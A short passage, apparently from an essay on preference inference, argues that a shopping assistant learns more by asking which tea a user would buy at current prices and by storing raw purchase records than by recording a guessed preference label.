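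The assistant should ask her which tea she wants at this week's prices rather than why she bought the old one. She can answer without knowing her own reasons, and because the prices have changed, her answer is a choice that separates the two readings and that the assistant can use next time. The models in the Deep Value Benchmark could not ask such a question.

Keeping both readings also affects what the assistant stores. If it writes "values low prices" in her profile and deletes the receipts, a later program won't be able to tell that the evidence fitted a liking for the tea equally well. *EpiPersona* (2026) prompts a language model to return nothing when it can't reasonably infer a lasting preference from a choice. That prevents a false entry, but it records nothing about either the tea or the price. The assistant would do better to store what she bought, what else was for sale and what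 each packet cost.
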